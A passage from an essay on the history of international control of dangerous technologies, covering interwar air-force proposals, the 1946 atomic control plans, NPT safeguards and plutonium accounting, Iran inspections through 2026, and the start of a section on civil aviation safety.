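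The other powers had reasons to refuse. Germany would not discuss a League force, which it expected France to dominate, until it had the same right to arms as everyone else. Britain and the United States did not want to commit to fighting whenever the League asked. Britain also used bombers to put down revolts in its empire, and its draft treaty of 1933 would have banned bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Hitler took Germany out of the conference that October, and the talks petered out the following year.

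The idea had support in Britain too, and Winston Churchill backed it between the wars. The most radical British versions would have had the League take over existing airlines as well as air forces. By the mid-1930s, as the fascist threat grew, some supporters were willing to let the League bomb aggressors. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces these views to British enthusiasm for flying and confidence in British aircraft and science as much as to fear. People who expected their own country to supply much of the League's air force could more easily imagine that force as impartial.

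The UN Charter did include a weaker version of the international air force. Members are supposed to keep national air-force units ready for joint action, but the UN has never formed the force.

Australia and New Zealand revived the idea of international ownership of civil aviation in January 1944. They agreed to press for an international authority that would own and operate the aircraft on the world's main air routes, while each country kept its domestic services. They took the proposal to a conference in Chicago that November. The conference rejected it and produced the Chicago Convention, which left airlines under national control.

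By then, American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft, and American airlines were well placed to win an open competition. Most American internationalists, like their government and the aviation industry, wanted as little regulation as possible. The British Labour Party wanted a powerful international body and put out a pamphlet called "Wings for Peace". But *Technological Internationalism and World Order* shows that such plans were also meant to protect British aviation and slow the spread of American airlines. If the world would not agree to international ownership, Australia and New Zealand wanted the governments of the British Commonwealth to own the main routes among themselves. This suggests that international ownership appealed most to countries that expected to lose without it, though they may also have been sincere about peace.

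### One owner for the dangerous work

After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy. That November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep it to itself. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

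The United States now needed a proposal to put to the commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to write it. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three senior managers from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. They finished their proposal, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in under eight weeks.

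In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously decided that the obvious solution, an agreement between states not to build bombs, could not work if it relied on inspection alone.

Part of the problem with atomic energy was technical. Most of the steps in turning mined uranium into power station fuel are also steps towards making a bomb, so inspectors would have had to watch every stage. A single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of the rare form that splits most easily) might have needed 300 inspectors. They would also have had to know as much as the people they were checking, because they couldn't have searched effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

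The consultants worried even more about people. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers policing and auditing. Foreign inspectors would have to question citizens of every rank, track where scientists worked and look into industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would dislike as much as anyone. Each country would also see its rivals running plants that could be converted to make bombs. A government that suspected its neighbour would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, even if the neighbour was innocent.

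The consultants could divide the field into a dangerous part and a fairly safe part because uranium was the only natural material that could keep a chain reaction going. Thorium, the other metal of interest, was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. The consultants counted four activities as dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and certain power reactors safe enough to leave to states and firms.

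An international Atomic Development Authority would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium, run the plants and lease fuel to everyone else. The main advantage is that cheating would be much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, so an inspector who found one wouldn't have to work out what the ore was for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. In the example of the race with an inspector, this would raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat, without requiring a large number of inspectors.

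The Authority would also do research, which would attract better scientists and help it notice new dangers. It could choose mines and plant designs that were easy to audit. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed. This addresses the other weakness in the earlier example, where a state that holds back is helpless while its rival builds. But it would also have put plants able to make bomb material in countries that had none.

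A weaker part of the plan was its use of "denatured" fuel in the power reactors that the consultants called safe. This fuel was mixed with another form of the same element so that it would not explode. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the additive with enough effort, and estimated that it might take two or three years to make a few bombs using one such reactor. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the plan depended too much on this speculative technique, which never worked as hoped. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, and some scientists made the same criticism at the time.

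The report also left open whether the Authority would destroy existing bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since the plan's supporters disagreed. The report set no date for the United States to stop making more bombs, and Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter that production could continue even after the Authority had opened.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

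President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he obtained the power to change the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on early warning, after which other countries could decide what to do. Baruch's most famous change was to call for swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, and to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. He also moved mining and refining from the Authority to private firms, which the Authority would license or inspect. This undercut much of the consultants' best argument, because a privately owned uranium mine would no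 longer be a warning sign in itself. Finally, he asked for a survey of uranium resources as a first step, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that instead began with disarmament. States would ban making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their veto.

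| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium mines** | The Authority owns them | Private firms may run them | States keep them |
| **First step** | Share information in stages | Survey uranium resources | Ban atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Production ends at a date left open | The United States gives them up late | Destroyed within three months |
| **A state that cheats** | Others get early warning and respond | Swift penalties, with no veto | Its own courts act, and the veto remains |

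The American government could not accept Gromyko's plan, which would have required it to destroy its bombs and trust other countries' promises. Its consultants had just declared such an arrangement hopeless. The Soviet government, though, may have thought it natural to start by eliminating the world's only atomic weapons, since they all belonged to its rival.

The negotiators spent much of 1946 arguing about the veto, and probably wasted their time. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the issue unimportant. But Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could hardly back down.

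At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. Talks continued without result. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Explanations of the failure

Critics at the time complained most about the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

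Better drafting might have made the order of the steps less of a problem. The American proposal of December 1945 had let the parties begin one stage before finishing the previous one. But any order would have left one side or the other exposed for a time, and the two sides disagreed about how much they would give up at each step.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify inspection itself as a more serious obstacle. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, and therefore where to bomb them. Soviet fears of this had some basis, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb. Such an attack was impractical partly because American planners did not know where the targets were.

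The American lead was another obstacle. Many officials thought a monopoly on the bomb gave them leverage over Stalin and made up for their small army in Europe. They also expected the monopoly to last. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years, partly because he believed the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the good uranium. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

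American officials were also badly informed about their own arsenal. In January 1946 a group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Secrecy had kept the numbers from the people who most needed them, so the government overestimated how large its advantage was and how long it would last, and was reluctant to bargain it away.

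Accurate figures would probably not have produced a treaty, though, because Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and committed himself fully to building one after Hiroshima. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the programme.

Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American bombs either. Gromyko's testimony is good evidence that Stalin would have refused any offer he thought likely. It is weaker evidence of what Stalin would have done if the United States had stopped production and begun to dismantle its weapons, because nobody made him that offer.

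Distrust was also growing for other reasons. The wartime allies were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In February 1946 the American public learned of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets, and support for international control fell sharply. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. This was a reasonable expectation, since many UN members were American allies.

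Some participants may not have wanted an agreement. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American government had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating so that the Soviets would get the blame. The Soviets hoped to embarrass the Americans and to learn about their bomb project. But the consultants seem to have believed in their plan, and Oppenheimer gave up on the negotiations only in 1947, when he asked the new American delegate to withdraw.

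Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Many think he sincerely offered the most he thought the United States could safely give, and preferred no deal to a weaker one. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda. Historians also disagree about whether Soviet spying did much to change American policy.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two powers of equal strength. Even a signed agreement might soon have broken down. They are also impressed that the idea got far enough for the United States to seriously consider giving up its atomic monopoly.

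The conclusion is persuasive, but it rests on one case, and historians know much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones. The explanations are also not independent. The Americans wanted to keep their lead partly because they distrusted Stalin, who wanted a bomb partly because the Americans had one. A change in one of these factors might therefore have weakened several others, especially in the autumn of 1945, before positions had hardened.

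*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than limited measures aimed at particular dangers. The histories of aviation and atomic energy both fit this, but the limited measures were not necessarily as good as a monopoly would have been. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

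### What the plans were meant to secure

The Acheson-Lilienthal report is unusually clear about what such a regime is for. It gave the Authority the "dual purpose" of promoting the beneficial use of atomic energy and maintaining security. In the terms used here, the same organisation was meant to provide both control of the trajectory and service to humanity.

The planners thought that controlling atomic energy and developing it depended on each other. The Authority would need useful work to attract people good enough to detect cheating, and it would need to control the dangerous materials before the rest of the world could safely use atomic energy. Many people at the time expected atomic energy to provide cheap electricity and new medicines, so an outright ban would have looked like a large sacrifice.

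The consultants said much more about control than about service. They raised hard questions about how the Authority should compensate countries for their uranium, who should get the electricity from its plants and how to share costs and benefits fairly, but left the answers to whoever wrote the charter. They estimated that the Authority's plants would produce about half of all atomic power. The Authority would have to place those plants to preserve the military balance as well as to meet the need for electricity, so a poor country with no strategic importance might have waited a long time for one.

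Baruch's version put more weight on control and relied on punishment to achieve it. Gromyko's plan would have removed the weapons but left each country in charge of its own plants, so it offered little protection against someone building new weapons. His proposed committee for exchanging scientific information promised a kind of benefit-sharing, and would also have been useful to the Soviet government, which was struggling to build its first reactor.

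Like the atomic plans, the plans for aviation aimed at both peace and prosperity, with an air force for the first and airlines for the second. They also had the same difficulty, which is that somebody still has to give the orders under "international" ownership. A League air force would probably have depended on Britain and France, and a UN atomic authority on the United States. Countries outside these groups were being asked to trust their rivals' friends with the most powerful weapons, with no way to take them back if that trust proved misplaced.

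Röhrlich observes that states eventually adopted the nuclear rules they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones available. Under the IAEA, for example, mines and plants stayed under national control.

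## What did the nuclear non-proliferation bargain secure?

Governments would not hand their nuclear plants to an international owner, so they settled for inspections in exchange for technical help. President Eisenhower proposed the idea at the United Nations in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries with uranium and plutonium would contribute some of it to an international bank, and a new agency would lend it out for power stations, farming and medicine. Material in the bank could not be used in weapons, but neither superpower would have to stop making more material.

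### Two aims, then a bargain

Under its Statute, the IAEA aims to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The second aim covers only help that the agency gives or supervises, so a state that built a bomb with its own uranium and engineers broke no promise to the agency.

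The bank played only a small role because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States alone signed agreements with dozens of them. Some of this help was used to develop nuclear explosives. Canada helped India build a research reactor that started up in 1960, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use both peacefully. Indian scientists made plutonium in that reactor and used it in a device they exploded in 1974, and their government described the test as peaceful.

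The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, went further than the Statute. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other states join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

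| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them |
| **II** | Non-nuclear states | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| **III** | Non-nuclear states | To accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material |
| **IV** | All parties | To respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to share equipment and know-how as fully as possible |
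| **VI** | All parties | To negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament |

Inspectors can check compliance with Articles II and III, but they can't verify whether states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and that article sets no deadline. The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first because the treaty's initial term was 25 years. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Any party can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

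### How inspectors account for plutonium

Under Article III, each non-nuclear state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The work then goes roughly as follows.

1. *Declaration.* The government lists its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of every plant that will hold any.
2. *Accounting.* Plant operators record everything that enters and leaves, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. From time to time they measure what they have and compare it with the books.
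3. *Seals and cameras.* Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage halls, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
4. *Inspection.* Inspectors check the books, count containers, measure a random selection of them and send samples to a laboratory in Austria.
5. *Report.* The agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

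The International Atomic Energy Agency can withdraw its own assistance from a state that breaks the rules, but it can't impose sanctions. That power lies with the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Council's five permanent members, who can each veto sanctions, are the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

The IAEA judges losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form that splits most easily) in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for some waste in manufacturing, and a skilled designer could use less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

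Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 500 kg in stock, adds 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, so the books say it should have 600 kg left. The operators measure 590 kg. The missing 10 kg is more than a significant quantity, but it might not be missing at all. If the measurements have an error of 1 per cent, which is what the IAEA expects at such plants, the uncertainty is

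8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

The problem gets worse if inspectors want to avoid false accusations. Suppose the 80 kg is a standard deviation, so that the error is smaller than this in about two years out of three. To accuse an honest plant no more than once in twenty years, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall under about 132 kg. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it was at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. To detect a theft of 8 kg as reliably, they would have to cut the measurement error to about 0.03 per cent.

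Measuring more often helps detect a sudden theft, because the plant handles about 667 kg a month and a 1 per cent error on that is less than 7 kg. It helps much less against a thief who takes a little each month, particularly if a badly set instrument is wrong in the same direction every time.

Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the example is realistic. At a smaller Japanese plant, Tokai, the operators reported in 2003 that they had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected. They later explained most of the gap, largely as plutonium that had gone into the waste, reducing it to 59 kg. Nobody seriously suspects Japan of stealing it. But inspectors at such a plant have to depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence, because the accounts can't rule out theft.

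Ordinary power reactors are much easier to inspect than plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because reactor fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Safeguards would therefore work better if fewer countries had such plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants would have agreed, but restricting the plants conflicts with the common reading of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which any member may build one if it admits inspectors.

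### What the inspectors missed and what they caught

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors check its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. In other buildings on the same site, and at places the inspectors did not know about, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors' job was to check what Iraq had declared, and they had little practical means of looking for anything else. They discovered the size of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country.

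In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it declare far more, including their uranium mines and the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit with a day's notice or less and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal how far uranium has been enriched there. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. A government that plans to cheat can decline it, though that may attract suspicion.

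South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them around 1990 and joined in 1991, but its president, F. W. de Klerk, did not publicly admit that the bombs had existed until 1993. To check that the government really had given them up, inspectors compared years of records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any had been kept back. The treaty had not prevented South Africa from arming, but it gave a government that wanted to disarm a way to convince its neighbours that it had done so.

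Inspectors discovered North Korea's deception almost at once. The country had joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, when it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Laboratory analysis showed several extractions. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. An agreement with the United States in 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

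Better inspection might have uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons program sooner. It would have made little difference in North Korea, where inspectors had already detected violations and no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing compliance.

### Iran and the limits of inspection

Wasil and colleagues describe what happened after an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept much closer inspection in exchange for relief from the sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually dropped the limits.

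The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235, which is enough for power station fuel. By 2021 Iran was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons use about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is complete at 60 per cent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Until then inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, and the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches the estimate of ten weapons in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran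 to UN Security Council*.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running and ended inspections there. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return, but Iran declared the agreement void that November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again.

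In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility". The 2015 deal had avoided the veto by allowing any of several members to restore the old UN sanctions without a vote that others could block. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

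The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on 13 November 2026 that his agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, though he did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. His inspectors don't know where Iran's highly enriched uranium is, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In the previous three months they had visited only the power station at Bushehr. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

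At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand to inspect the bombed sites until it had condemned the bombing (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

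Iran's complaint has some merit, though it is partly self-serving, since Iran had failed for years to explain the uranium traces before anyone bombed it. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The United States has also offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. In 1946, the Soviet Union similarly feared that inspectors would show its enemies where to aim. If governments come to believe that cooperating with inspectors makes an attack more likely, safeguards will be harder to maintain everywhere.

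Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspectors counted Iran's uranium but didn't stop Iran from enriching it ever closer to weapons grade. The strikes stopped enrichment at the known plants, but they may have made Iran's leaders more likely to want a bomb, and they left everyone else unable to tell whether Iran is making one. Iran remains in the treaty for now. A senior clerical body had called for a discussion of withdrawal, but in late November the foreign ministry said that nobody had notified it of a decision to leave, as Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports.

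### Why nine countries and not twenty-five?

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25. He had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, but many of his officials were worried too. Today there are nine nuclear powers, now that China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

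Young's formula shows how much the treaty's score depends on what would have happened without it. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the best possible result is assumed here to be the five that the treaty recognises. If there would have been 25 without the treaty, its effectiveness is (9 − 25) / (5 − 25), or 0.8. The score drops to 0.6 if there would have been 15, and to 0.2 if there would have been only ten. All three scores also include, as part of the treaty's effect, everything else that discouraged governments from building bombs.

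Alliances probably did a great deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea were rich or rapidly industrialising countries with dangerous neighbours, and all three relied on American protection. When South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea backed down. American officials also shut down two attempts by Taiwan to develop nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that pressure from a powerful ally can be more persuasive than a treaty, at least with governments that depend on that ally.

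Cost and difficulty may explain why many poorer countries never tried to build a bomb. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market but made no real progress before it gave up in 2003. Pakistan, however, was poor and succeeded. Cost also doesn't explain restraint in the countries best able to build a bomb, such as Sweden, Canada and West Germany, which could easily have afforded one.

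The effect of norms is harder to measure. Sweden seriously considered building a bomb in the 1950s and abandoned the idea after a long public argument, though it may also have expected American help in a war. The belief that respectable countries don't have nuclear weapons has probably spread because so many countries have signed a treaty against them, so the norm's effect is hard to separate from the treaty's.

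Some governments signed the treaty because they had already decided against the bomb, so the treaty may not explain their restraint. Argentina and Brazil, for example, wound down their nuclear rivalry around the end of military rule and joined only in 1995 and 1998. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to correct for this by taking account of how likely each country was to join. It still finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result is encouraging, but there are few nuclear programmes to study, and it is hard to capture in data what a government privately intended when it signed.

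The treaty and the alliances also reinforced each other. In the earlier example of the race, safeguards would serve as the inspector, and an alliance would provide the guarantee that makes it safe to hold back. The United States could also use the treaty as a clear standard for judging the behaviour of its ally South Korea. If either the treaty or the alliances had been missing, there would probably be more nuclear powers, but nobody can say how many more.

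### Who received the benefits?

Nuclear power stations produced about 2,670 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, then a record and roughly 9 per cent of the world's supply. The share was nearly twice as high in the mid-1990s. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. Accidents have killed far fewer people, even on high estimates of Chernobyl's death toll.

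The regime deserves some of the credit, since suppliers would have been more reluctant to export reactors without safeguards. But the benefits are concentrated in a few countries. The United States, China and France generate more than half of all nuclear electricity, and all three would have had reactors without the treaty. Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa.

Poorer members have gained more from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which works in about 150 countries and territories. Through the programme, scientists released male tsetse flies sterilised with radiation on the main island of Zanzibar, and within a few years the island was free of the fly, which carries a cattle disease. The agency also helped laboratories in Africa and Asia test for rinderpest, a cattle plague that veterinarians eradicated worldwide by 2011. Other projects train radiotherapy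 staff in countries with little cancer treatment.

The programme is small, however. Its main fund receives roughly 100 million euros a year, or well under a million per country. Contributions to that fund are voluntary, whereas the money for safeguards comes mostly from the regular budget, which members must pay. Poorer members have long complained about this difference. It suggests that the richest governments regard safeguards as the agency's essential task and the programme as an extra.

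The two aims can also conflict. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving certain kinds of IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argued that countries with nuclear power have not been much more likely to pursue them, partly because a power programme brings closer attention and makes sanctions more costly. Both may be right, since training people to handle plutonium is much more useful for making a bomb than selling a country a power station and fuel.

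In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium at home. A South Korean company built it four power reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. Under this model, a country gets nuclear power without enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can also make material for weapons. Most other countries have been unwilling to renounce enrichment permanently, partly because they would then depend on foreign suppliers for fuel. The Emirates' restraint also did not keep Barakah out of the region's wars. The IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone damaged electrical equipment there in May 2026 and forced the plant to use its emergency diesel generators.

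### The promise to disarm

India has always objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, only because they tested early. In 1998, after India's second round of tests, Jaswant Singh, who advised the prime minister and soon became foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". India had an interest in saying so, but many members of the treaty share its objection.

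Non-nuclear states had another grievance in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against selling reactors and fuel to countries without full safeguards. This let India buy both while keeping its nuclear weapons. South Africa had given up its weapons and Brazil its plans for them, but neither got a better deal than India.

Defenders of the treaty can say that it didn't create the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Five countries had the bomb in 1968, and a treaty that ignored this would have had no chance. The treaty also protects states without the bomb, which are safer if their neighbours don't arm. This is a good argument for accepting the division for a time but a weaker one for accepting it permanently, which is why Article VI, the commitment to pursue disarmament negotiations, matters so much.

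The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2025 they had 12,241, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). It is doubtful that Article VI caused much of this reduction. The arsenals grew enormously in the treaty's first sixteen years, and the largest cuts came when the Cold War ended, through agreements between Washington and Moscow.

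New START, the last of those agreements, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, so no agreement now limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Both countries could add warheads fairly quickly because many of their missiles can carry more than they now do.

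Members of the NPT met in New York that April and May for their five-yearly review conference. It ended without an agreed document, as had the conferences of 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts in search of a compromise. By the last one, he had removed the call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, and any mention of North Korea's weapons. Only one disputed paragraph on Iran remained, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

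Participants blamed each other for the 11th NPT Review Conference's failure to reach consensus. The American delegate said that Iran had held the other members "hostage". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to the American government's insistence on mentioning Iran, and also criticises the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute also blocked agreement at each of the conferences in 2015 and 2022, and thinks the conferences should not focus on such disputes.

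A failed conference does not cancel anyone's obligations, and the treaty survived earlier failures. These meetings are also a poor test of support for the treaty, because they require consensus and one government can block what nearly all the others want. But the document was so weak that it would not have committed the nuclear powers to much even if every government had accepted it.

More than 70 frustrated governments have tried another route by joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 and bans the weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty hasn't removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will slowly make the weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties did with landmines.

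After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep renouncing the bomb while the nuclear powers neglected their side of the bargain. The record only partly supports her. Non-nuclear states have complained about Article VI for half a century, but hardly any has left the treaty or armed itself for that reason. Most states that came close to a bomb feared a particular enemy. The more immediate danger may be that countries such as South Korea, where polls regularly show majority support for a national bomb, lose confidence in American protection.

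## How did civil aviation become safe, and what do its rules leave out?

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, applies the same rules to all 193 members, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five countries a right that it denies to all others. Flying has become far safer since governments signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December 1944. The Chicago conference had rejected international ownership of the main air routes, so its members had to find a way to make flying safe while each country kept its own airlines and laws.

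### What the governments wanted

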